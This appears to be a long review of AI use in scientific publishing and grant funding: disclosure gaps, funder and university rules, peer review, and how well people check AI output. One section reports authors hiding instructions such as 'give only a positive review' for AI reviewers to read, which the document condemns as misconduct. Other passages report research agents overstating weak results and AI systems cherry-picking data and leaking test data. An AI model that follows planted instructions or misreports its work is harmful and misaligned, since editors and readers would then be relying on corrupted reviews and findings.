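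In *JAMA Network Open*, Wolfrath and colleagues' detector flagged 195 articles, of which only 6 (3.1%) included a disclosure of AI help with writing. The detector missed another nine articles that had such a disclosure, whose authors may have used AI too lightly to reach its threshold of 10% AI text. False alarms are also a bigger concern here. In the months before AI chatbots became popular, the detector flagged between 0% and 2.2% of articles. A steady false alarm rate of 1% would account for about 70 of the 195 flags.

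Even a perfect detector of AI text would not show who had broken a disclosure rule. Evanko and Di Natale's detector could not tell whether a model had written, translated or edited a passage, and many journals exempt the lightest editing from disclosure. The same problem affects He and Bu's best-known figure, that in early 2025 about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Their method estimates AI content across a large group of papers and cannot show which papers used AI. Some authors may have used it only in ways their journals did not require them to disclose. The gap between use and disclosure is probably still large, since studies using several methods have found it, but its exact size is unknown.

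### Why authors keep quiet

Avi Staiman, who says he has trained more than 30,000 researchers in responsible AI use, reports in The Scholarly Kitchen that fear is the main reason they give him for not disclosing their use of AI. Several people handle each submission, and one editor or reviewer who dislikes AI can get it rejected. Other authors do not know what to report, see no reward for the extra work, or do not realise that their software includes AI. Some expect that nobody will check. Staiman owns a company that edits researchers' manuscripts, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject but also an unusual view of it, because the company is getting more requests to remove the traces of AI from texts.

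*Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), Times Higher Education's article on He and Bu's study, gives the same explanation in its headline. He and Bu had only suggested it, alongside unfamiliar and ambiguous rules, and had not asked any authors about their motives. In a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers, which Ans and colleagues cite, 17% of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% said they had not but would be willing to. Researchers who gave these answers may not think the omission is serious.

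In the best-known experiment on stigma, Niszczota and Conway (2023, *Judgements of research co-created by Generative AI*) asked 402 Americans, recruited online, to judge a distinguished senior scientist who had delegated part of a project. Each participant saw only one version, in which the scientist delegated either to a PhD student with two years' experience or to a language model such as ChatGPT. In both versions, the scientist credited the help in the acknowledgements. Participants rated five stages of research, from generating ideas to analysing results, on a seven-point scale.

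When the scientist had used the language model, participants trusted them less to oversee future projects (d = −0.80, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations and 0.8 is conventionally considered large). Participants also rated the delegation as less morally acceptable (d = −0.78) and expected less accurate results (d = −0.85). On average, ratings were about one point lower on a seven-point scale. The difference was smallest for statistical analysis but appeared at every stage of research.

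This supports, with some reservations, the idea that authors have something to fear. The participants in 2023 were laypeople rather than editors or reviewers, and most had never used ChatGPT. More importantly, every scientist in the experiment had disclosed the help, so the result shows a penalty for delegating to AI but not whether an author does better by disclosing it or by saying nothing. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe a more relevant experiment from 2026. Readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by a language model highest for clarity, and those written entirely by a model lowest for quality and trust. They trusted the text more when it came with a disclosure, and speculated about its origin when it did not. Disclosure may therefore do an author little harm if a model only lightly edited the text, but could do considerable harm if it wrote the whole text.

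Journals could reduce the uncertainty by saying what happens to authors who disclose AI use. Matsubara notes that they rarely do, so an author may fear that an AI statement will lower a polished manuscript's score. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (2025), a study of editors in health professions education, advises journals to be more open about their non-punitive stance. There is some reason to doubt that disclosure is safe, because the AACR journals rejected manuscripts with detected AI text more often before peer review. The editors may have rejected these papers because they were weaker, not out of prejudice, and were not necessarily reacting to a disclosure.

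Disclosing AI use is riskier for some authors than for others. Of the 51 medical education articles that disclosed it, 42 came from countries where English is not the native language. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that admitting to AI translation can reveal an author's language background to reviewers who may be biased, and they suggest hiding such statements during review. However, an honest statement made in advance may help an author who is later accused of concealing AI use.

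### Disclosure without checking

Authors who disclose AI use mostly report using it for editing. At ICLR, 96.5% of disclosure statements mentioned editing the paper, and only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data, the task for which the surveyed computer scientists thought disclosure most necessary. One thorough statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. In it, the authors said that they had developed all the ideas themselves and took full responsibility for the text. The papers had no authors in common, although Mohapatra and Pruthi first suspected that they did. A detector classified the statement as AI-generated.

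Only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements accepted responsibility for the AI-assisted work, although 71% of the surveyed researchers expected this. In medical education, most statements did accept it, but they averaged 43 words and described the AI use superficially. Ans and colleagues suspect that such "safe" disclosure is more performative than informative. *Back to Basics* proposes that every author tick a box taking full responsibility for the data, analyses and interpretations, though this is easy to do. In Kozminski University's *Who is responsible for knowledge created with AI?*, Professor Morgan-Thomas argues that journals should ask whether authors can defend their claims, whatever tools they used.

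The drug study's four authors could truthfully have written that an AI research agent ran the analysis and drafted the text, and that they took full responsibility for both. That statement would have met most journals' rules, but the regression would still have used the wrong column. Zhan and Moore want disclosures to include the extent of human review, and Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest a template in which authors say what they did, for example that two of them tested the generated code. Authors could lie about that too, but an editor can at least ask about a specific claim such as "one of us compared every variable in the regression with the data file." The study's submitting author could not honestly have made that claim.

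## Rules of funders and institutions for proposals and peer review

Suppose the four researchers behind the drug study want money for a follow-up trial, and the agent that drafted their paper also drafts their grant application. An application mostly describes what a team plans to do and contains few results that anyone could check, so a funder depends on the applicants even more than a journal depends on its authors. Like journals, funders hold people responsible for whatever they submit, but some funders also limit how much of the application AI may write.

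### Applying to the NIH

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal funder of biomedical research, has one of the strictest rules. Since the application deadline of 25 September 2025, NIH (2025) has refused to consider applications if AI has substantially developed them or any of their sections. It expects the institutions and teams it funds to propose original ideas, and it does not regard such applications as the applicants' own original work.

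The NIH rule is stricter than the authorship rules in medical journals, under which the four authors could publish an AI-drafted paper if they disclosed the drafting and took responsibility for the text. At NIH, disclosure and a thorough check would not make their application acceptable. The rule also doesn't distinguish between the origin of an idea and the origin of its wording. A researcher who has worked on a hypothesis for ten years breaks the rule if she lets a model write the background section, even though the idea is hers. Someone who takes a hypothesis from a model and writes it up by hand has a less original idea, but the application contains no AI-written text for a detector to identify.

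NIH plans to use detection software to find AI-written applications. This software can raise false alarms, as it does at journals, and NIH's notice does not define "substantially". If NIH detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, which handles misconduct in federally funded health research. At the same time, it can disallow costs, suspend or terminate the grant, and withhold future awards.

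In a May 2026 reminder, NIH and the Office of Research Integrity also ask researchers to describe clearly in their applications how they used AI. An applicant who admits that a model drafted the research plan therefore gives NIH a reason to reject the application. Some universities also require a signed certification. *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), requires the principal investigator, who leads the project, to certify that the ideas are original and that AI did not substantially develop any section. UCSF can cite the certification if something goes wrong, but it has no better way than NIH to check whether it is true.

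NIH also limits each principal investigator to six applications per calendar year, not counting training and conference grants. It set the limit because it had evidence that AI tools had enabled principal investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round, which it thought could unfairly strain the review process. This rule is easier to defend than the refusal of AI-written text, because NIH can count applications without an AI-text detector and nobody could seriously claim to be ready to lead 40 projects.

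The limit affects few people, because few investigators averaged more than six applications a year. It has not stopped the total from growing. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reported in September that more than 35,000 applications were under review for the January 2027 funding round, even though the deadlines for small-business grants had not yet passed. The previous record was 33,640. NIH does not attribute the increase to AI.

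### How other funders differ

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) set out its rules in the *Notice to Research Community* (2023). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which includes Britain's seven research councils, set out its own in *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) are non-binding advice to researchers, research organisations and funders.

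| Body | Applicants | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | May not submit applications or sections that AI substantially developed | May not use generative AI to analyse or critique applications |
| NSF | Encouraged to state whether and how they used AI | May not upload any part of a proposal to an AI tool that NSF has not approved |
| UKRI | Expected to be open about substantive use; may not generate an application or a section without human involvement | May use AI only to improve the language of a review, without entering any of the application |
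| European Commission | Should declare substantial use | Should avoid substantial use |

If the agent drafted a section of the drug team's application and one of the authors then reworked it, UKRI would probably accept it because a person was involved, but NIH might still decide that AI had substantially developed the section. UKRI promises that declaring AI use will not affect the assessment, and tells assessors not to speculate about whether an applicant used AI. These rules make disclosure safer, provided that assessors follow them. Applicants need not declare minimal use, such as translating an application into English or shortening it.

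Other funders' rules are mostly similar to UKRI's. The charity Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* requires applicants to declare their use of AI, with some exceptions. The European Research Council, which funds basic research for the EU, stated in December 2023 that applicants may get help from AI but keep full and sole responsibility as authors. The Australian Research Council (2026) and Australia's medical research council updated their policies in April 2026. Both policies allow AI as a support tool but leave responsibility and decisions with people.

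The European Commission published the third edition of its guidelines on 8 May 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines* (2026). The Commission describes the changes as targeted and technical in *Updated guidance on generative AI in research*. The second edition, *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2025), warned that models invent citations. The third adds that a model may summarise a real paper wrongly, and makes researchers responsible for checking the references, the content of what they cite and the summaries.

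### Why reviewing is a separate problem

A scientist who reviews the drug team's application receives an unpublished idea in confidence. For this reason, NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bans reviewers from using generative AI for their critiques. A model needs detailed information about the application to write a useful critique, and nobody can guarantee where an online tool will send or store that information, or who will see it. Reviewers must sign an agreement that includes the ban, although NIH may make exceptions for technology that a reviewer needs for accessibility. NSF reasons similarly and treats anything a reviewer uploads to an outside tool as having entered the public domain.

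Confidentiality cannot justify a complete ban, because some models run on a reviewer's own computer. STM Publishing News' *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review* reports that several scientists made this point to NIH in 2023. In the same article, the psychiatric geneticist Jake Michaelson called the ban a "technophobic retreat". He thought reviewers could use AI to find points they had overlooked, assess work outside their field and soften remarks that sounded petty. He would rather have his proposals reviewed by ChatGPT than by a lazy human. NSF's rule could allow such uses, because it covers only tools that NSF has not approved.

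A second objection to AI reviews would apply even if the model were perfectly secure. An applicant who uses AI to describe her own plan can check the text against what she means to do, but a reviewer is asked for her own judgement. If a model decides that the drug team's sample is too small and the reviewer merely signs the review, the panel will mistake the model's opinion for an expert's. The reviewer could not give her own reasons for the objection, because she had none, and the applicants could not ask her for them if the funder withheld her name.

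UKRI's policy is the clearest on this point. UKRI chooses assessors for their knowledge and judgement, and forbids them to use AI to understand, summarise or evaluate an application. The European Commission is almost as strict. It allows reviewers to search for background information with AI, but counts help with understanding the main elements of a paper as substantial use, which they should avoid. Both positions seem too restrictive when applied to Michaelson's suggestion that a reviewer write her critique first and then ask a secure model what she missed. She has still formed her own judgement, and can defend or reject each of the model's suggestions. However, a funder cannot tell from the finished critique whether she wrote hers before consulting the model.

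Heavy workloads make it more tempting for reviewers to sign critiques written by a model. Three assigned reviewers write critiques of each NIH application, so 35,000 applications require about 105,000 critiques. To cope with the volume, NIH panels will discuss only 30–35% of applications in most meetings for the January 2027 round, instead of the usual half or so. NIH will still consider funding undiscussed applications from the middle third. A reviewer who had signed a model's critique of one of these applications would not have to defend it to the panel.

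### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Some authors have tried to exploit reviewers who break these rules by hiding prompts in their documents. A hidden prompt is an instruction that a human reader does not see but an AI system may process, such as white text on a white background or text in the file's metadata. If a reviewer uploads the document and asks for an assessment, the model may follow the author's instruction as well as the reviewer's.

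In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints, mostly in computer science, by researchers at 14 institutions. Some were commands to give only a positive review. A Waseda University professor who had co-written one of the papers defended the practice as a check on lazy reviewers who used AI despite a ban. That defence might justify an instruction to insert an odd word, which would expose a reviewer who used AI, but it does not explain a request for praise.

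The organisers of ICML, a machine learning conference, said that hiding a prompt in a paper to win a favourable review was scientific misconduct, even though their reviewers were not supposed to use language models to write reviews. They compared it to offering a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer is forbidden to accept it. This seems right, and it means that the author and reviewer can both be at fault for the same review, the author for trying to corrupt it and the reviewer for using a language model to write it.

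The Commission first addressed hidden prompts in the third edition of its guidelines. It advises funders that use AI in their internal processes to prohibit hidden prompts where relevant and to build safeguards into the systems that handle applications. Banning AI reviews also gives some protection, because a hidden prompt has no effect on a reviewer who reads the document herself.

### Funders that test AI themselves

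That protection would disappear if funders used AI to assess applications. The European Commission allows AI to improve funders' internal processes but not to help judge the scientific content of projects. UKRI is more willing to experiment. Its *Improving the funding service* lists eight changes to assessment, including a trial that will compare AI's conclusions about past applications with UKRI's actual decisions. According to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*, UKRI is introducing the changes from October 2026 and intends to keep human judgement central.

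Testing AI on past applications puts no current applicant at risk. However, close agreement with UKRI's panels would show only that AI can imitate them, including any mistakes they tend to make, not that it can identify good research. The test would also probably not show how AI handles hidden prompts, since past applicants had no reason to expect an AI reader and are unlikely to have included any.

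UKRI has a practical reason to look for alternatives. The Innovation and Research Caucus' *Rebuilding the Assessment System*, a study of the British agency Innovate UK, reports that four in five applicants now use generative AI to prepare their bids. Applicants can produce a plausible application with much less work than before, but assessing one still takes about as much. The study adds that this makes it less clear what assessment scores measure. A well-argued plan is now weaker evidence that the applicant understands the subject.

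UKRI will also address this more directly by using in-person checks, such as interviews, for higher-risk awards. It already bans generative AI during interviews. An interviewer could ask the drug team why they chose a particular dose, and would soon learn whether anyone on the team knew. Interviews take time, but unlike a signed declaration, they test whether applicants can answer for what they submitted.

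### What institutions ask and what they provide

Funders generally leave it to universities to prepare researchers for these duties. *Review and Analysis of UK Institutional Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use* (Uttley, 2026), written for the UK Committee on Research Integrity, covers what 44 higher education institutions and 23 national research organisations had published on AI use by September 2025. Uttley did not include pages that required a login, so some institutions may provide more than she found.

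Of the 44 institutions, 27 (61%) had guidance that focused on teaching and student assessment. Only 12 (27%) had separate guidance for research, and six (14%) went beyond permissions and prohibitions to help researchers develop the skills they needed. One had a position statement, a strategy, a policy and detailed guidance that fitted together. The national organisations were more active, and 18 of the 23 (78%) had published a strategy, policy or discussion paper. They tended to present AI as an opportunity, whereas the universities concentrated on misconduct and compliance.

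Uttley found broad agreement that researchers remain accountable for the accuracy and integrity of AI-assisted work, including errors and biases that come from the tool. The guidance makes university leaders responsible for setting a direction and keeping policies consistent across departments. If the regression in the drug study is wrong, guidance of this kind holds the authors accountable for the error, but it holds no one accountable for giving them an agent without teaching them how to check its work.

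Guidance in the United States follows the same pattern. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Academic Research* (Ganguly, Johri and colleagues, 2025) analysed guidance for researchers at 30 research-intensive universities. The universities referred researchers to funders and publishers for current rules and expected them to learn about the models' limitations. Overall, the guidance made individual researchers responsible for compliance and accountable for any lapses. UCSF does this with its certificate, in which the principal investigator personally promises to follow a federal rule.

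It is reasonable to hold researchers responsible because they know the project and decide what to submit, but an employer who demands careful checking should also make it possible. The European Commission asks research organisations to provide training at every career level, especially on verifying output, and to run their own secure AI tools where possible and necessary. Uttley describes how some British universities already do this, with centrally managed tools that do not pass on data to train models, lists of approved tools for data of different sensitivity, and workshops run by libraries. Many universities also prohibit AI detectors as unreliable, so a British researcher's employer may ban the kind of software that NIH uses to screen applications.

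Time for checking AI output gets much less attention. The Commission's recommendations to organisations cover training, guidance and tools, but not time. Uttley warns that verification and oversight may become a new form of hidden labour, and she reports no university that sets time aside for them. If an agent saves the drug team three weeks and a proper check of its analysis takes one, the team still saves two weeks, but only if nobody expects them to spend all three on the next application. Uttley's questions for future research include how far researchers actually verify AI-generated content and whether training changes what they do.

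## How well people check AI-generated research

Journals, funders and universities make people responsible for AI output on the assumption that they can find its errors. Nobody in the drug study tried to find them, and it is not obvious how many an author who tried would find or how long it would take.

### What there is to check

Checking a paper involves several different jobs, and software helps much more with some than with others.

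| Step | Question | What the checker needs | What software can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Does the cited work exist and support the sentence? | The cited text | Look up the reference; flag doubtful matches |
| Data | Are these the right measurements, and are any missing? | The raw data and a description of each column | Flag gaps and impossible values |
| Code | Does the program do what the paper describes? | The code, the data and the ability to read both | Rerun the code and compare the results with the paper |
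| Statistics | Does the method suit the study? | Training in statistics and knowledge of the design | Recalculate reported figures |
| Inference | Do the results support the conclusion? | Knowledge of the field | Suggest objections for a person to judge |

*sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that does some of the easier checking. It checks references and looks for numbers or labels that differ between the text, tables and figures. It would probably have found the drug study's nonexistent reference, but not the mistake in the regression. Rerunning the code would not have revealed that mistake either, because it would have read the same wrong column and produced the same result. To find it, someone had to know which column held the readings from after treatment and check which one the code used.

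*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) gives an example of a more careful check. Before submitting an agent-written paper to ALIFE, a conference on artificial life, researchers confirmed that the code tested the stated hypotheses and that the tables and figures matched its output. After adding statistical analyses, they changed a claim that one method "significantly exceeds" another to say that the two performed about equally well. They also removed several citations that did not support the text and added important ones that the agent had left out. In all, they inserted words amounting to 17.5% of the manuscript's length and deleted 10.7%, although some changes only improved the writing.

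Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, state the author's duty as a formula. An author may present a claim *g* as warranted only if V(*g*) = 1, meaning that people have completed the checks appropriate to that kind of claim, and R(*g*), the set of people who take responsibility for it, is not empty. The author need not repeat every technical operation but must understand the main steps from the evidence to the claim and be ready to defend them. The formula treats checking as either complete or incomplete, but the number of errors that completed checks still miss also matters.

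### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a paper makes 40 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that the paper contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If the author catches and corrects 80% of errors, each claim's chance of being wrong falls to 0.2%, and the paper's chance of containing an error falls to 1 − 0.998⁴⁰, or about 8%.

Checking all 40 claims in a paper at 15 minutes each takes ten hours, so someone who signs five such papers a week would need 50 hours for checking alone. If she can spare only one hour for each paper, she can check four claims chosen at random, which lowers the chance of an error from 33% to 31%.

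The result depends heavily on the error rate. If each claim had a 5% chance of being wrong, 87% of papers would contain an error before the check and 33% after it. Errors are rarely independent, since one wrong column can spoil every claim that depends on it. At the same average error rate, this clustering leaves fewer papers with errors but more errors in each of them. For autonomous systems, an assumed error rate of 1% may be much too low. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which four of seven AI-generated manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers, though newer systems may do better.

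### Experiments with planted errors

An 80% catch rate is optimistic for human readers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which peer reviewers found a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into a manuscript. Training the reviewers helped little. At those rates, the 40-claim paper would still have a 23–26% chance of containing an error. An author should do better than a reviewer, who often cannot see the data or code and has less time for the paper.

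There seems to be no published trial in which scientists search AI-written papers for planted errors, so nobody knows whether they would find more or fewer than in human-written ones. One reason to expect fewer is that bad writing used to be a warning sign. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers took clear prose as evidence of clear thought, but no longer can because anyone can now generate competent academic prose.

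To test AI reviewers, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. People can easily miss omissions too. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a generated review that seemed competent at first but had left out eleven of the papers the researchers had assigned. They could tell because they knew which papers should have been there.

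Litvak did not measure false alarms, which matter because an author has to spend time on each one. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers had raised to be correct, so a person would have to weed out nearly one in five. AI reviewers also repeated one another more often, making the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. A second AI reviewer will therefore probably add less than a second human one.

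AI systems differ widely in how many errors they catch. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), two openly available models built to review machine learning papers caught less than 3% of the planted errors, even in their own field. The best systems caught more than 80% of the errors in one broad category. Readers therefore learn very little from an author's statement that she ran an AI check unless she also names the system.

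### Two agent-written papers and their expert reviewers

Planted errors mostly test whether a reader can spot a local fault. To test whether whole studies are sound, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

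They rejected both, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented data. The worst faults were in how the agents designed their studies and drew conclusions. They tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, dropped them too soon, and presented the weak negative results as findings. One reviewer objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

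These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and this kind of grading takes experts days. Few people who sign an agent's paper will be as well prepared. The reviewers also found the prose so dense and heavily hedged that they struggled to tell what the agents had done, which would slow down any checker. But they knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Two papers are a very small sample, although rerunning one question with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results. Both papers were also plainly poor, so the study cannot show how often experts would catch a single wrong number in an otherwise good paper.

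The agents also had AI systems review their drafts. Their self-reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the experts' objections. However, the self-reviews listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A human author could have made better use of the same reviews by deciding which objections were fatal. The self-reviewer was never given a good paper, so it is unknown whether it would have accepted one.

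### When output grows faster than review

Software companies have already faced more AI output than people have time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting) from January 2024 to April 2026.

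The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number she approved without comment. AI reviewers did much of the reviewing that people didn't, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from about 19% to 84%. If laboratories respond in the same way, more papers will have co-authors who only skimmed them, as three did with the drug study.

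The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and that maintenance problems may take longer to appear. The result is even less reassuring for science, because faulty software often fails a test or annoys a customer, whereas a wrong regression can sit in a paper for years without causing a visible failure. Outsiders often cannot check for such errors themselves. In a 2018 study cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, researchers requested the data and code behind 204 *Science* papers but reproduced the findings of only 26% of them.

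### Physicians who received wrong advice

Even people with time to check a machine's output may accept it when their own judgement or the evidence should have led them to reject it. This tendency is called automation bias. The best experiments on it with language models have involved physicians.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group that received error-free recommendations.

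That gap probably overstates the harm, because the trial had no group without AI. Some of the difference may come from missing out on good advice in three cases, not from following bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without advice.

Wrong advice may be harder to reject when a citation seems to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then answer again after seeing an AI system's answer with citations. Overall, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the system wrongly contradicted a correct answer and none of its citations seemed to support it, the physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases.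 When at least one citation did seem to support the system, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with seemingly supportive citations may have been harder. Still, an author who confirms that a reference exists may then be too ready to believe the sentence that cites it.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the share for very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and the readers had first seen ten correct ones, which may have encouraged them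 to trust the system.

The problem may be less severe in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where physicians with and without a chatbot's help wrote almost indistinguishable notes. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison did not test how physicians respond to wrong advice.

Scientists may check AI output better than these physicians because they usually have weeks instead of minutes and can rerun an analysis. They may also do worse, because they often work on questions nobody has answered, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. The size of the effect in a hospital experiment is therefore a poor guide to its size in a laboratory. But scientists are probably not immune to it, since physicians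 also have expertise and strong reasons to get the answer right.

### Loss of skill

People who use AI routinely may also become worse at the work they are supposed to check. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors used to working with AI performed without it. In late 2021, the four Polish centres in the study introduced AI that helps to spot growths in the bowel, Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before then and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so the true effect could be small or very large.

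The study was observational, and something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Spotting a growth on a moving image also differs greatly from noticing that a regression uses the wrong variable. The result is best taken as a reason to test whether scientists who delegate their analyses get worse at checking them. Students may be at greater risk than these doctors, who had learned to work without AI first.

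### What improves checking

One of the better-supported remedies is to make a judgement before seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It does not remove the problem, which persisted among Chanda and colleagues' physicians even though they had all answered first. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also answered first when they estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. Wrong AI advice still led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made their errors larger.

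A scientist could do something similar by writing down, before the agent starts, which variables the analysis should use, which test suits the design and roughly how large an effect would be plausible. The drug study's submitting author would then have been able to compare the code with her written note, "readings from after treatment". Writing these notes would have taken her a few minutes, and the check would work even if the agent's report read perfectly.

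Asking the agent to explain itself is less reliable. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. An explanation that points to a line of code may therefore help, while a fluent paragraph defending the analysis may make over-reliance worse.

Warnings can help if they are specific. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had AI training. Some saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. Others also saw its general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot show which part of the warning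 worked. A green rating on a wrong answer could also do harm, particularly if the models make the same mistakes.

Checkers also need to see more than the finished paper. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) describes a study of two AI research systems that chose favourable datasets, let test data leak into training, or selected their best results afterwards, faults that were easy to miss in the paper alone. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports that audits of such cases were right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript, little better than chance, and 81.5% of the time when they also had the records of the work. An author who does not keep the agent's code and logs is therefore much less likely to find its mistakes.

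Mo proposes automated checks on everything, human inspection of flagged items and a random sample, and full human review of high-stakes claims. Sampling can estimate how often a system makes mistakes, but a particular paper can still contain an error that the sample missed. An author with one hour should therefore spend it on the claims that would do the most damage if wrong. In the drug study, the author would open the data file and trace the main regression back to its columns.

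## Fabricated references and how they are counted

Nobody knows how many published papers contain an AI error that their authors missed, because finding an error such as a wrong regression means redoing the analysis. Fabricated references, which are citations to works that do not exist, are much easier to count. In ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led one of the largest counts, describes the core of his method as checking whether a paper exists. A fabricated reference in a published paper is also good evidence that none of the paper's authors looked it up.

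### How a language model invents a paper

Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, trace fabricated references to how language models work. During training, a model learns to predict which words are likely to follow others. References are easy to imitate because their form hardly varies. When asked for a source on a narrow topic, a model can produce the surname of someone who works on it, a title made of the field's usual phrases, and a journal that publishes such articles. The parts fit together, but predicting likely words does not involve checking that the paper exists. The user usually gets no estimate of how certain the answer is.

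One paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, attributes a 2014 article on occupational choices and the gender wage gap to the economist Claudia Goldin. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, could not match the title to any of her works, and the cited page numbers belong to an unrelated article. In a cruder case, another NeurIPS paper credits two sources to "Firstname Lastname and Others".

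In a test that Resnik and Hosseini cite, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced 176 references on mental health, and about one in five did not exist. The rate ranged from 6% to 46% depending on the disorder. Some newer tools check references before showing them, which has lowered the rate but not to zero. Fabricated references have also turned out to be a problem in the final versions of published articles. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, cited a suggestion that this was unlikely, which was reasonable to expect because journals have editors and reviewers.

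### From reference lists to an estimate

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers published since 2020. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The procedure had five steps:

1. Software extracted each paper's reference list and picked out the titles.
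2. It compared each title with two large databases of scholarly works, allowing for small differences in spelling. This matched 95.1% of the references.
3. A language model set aside references to news stories, websites and other non-academic sources, which left 2.33% unmatched. Extracting the remaining titles again, more carefully, reduced this to 1.54%.
4. The researchers searched Google Scholar for whatever was left. They accepted a reference if they found a clear record of the work or if several other papers cited the same title.
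5. They subtracted the error rate from before language models. Some real works always fail to match, and the unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, so they attributed only the later excess to AI.

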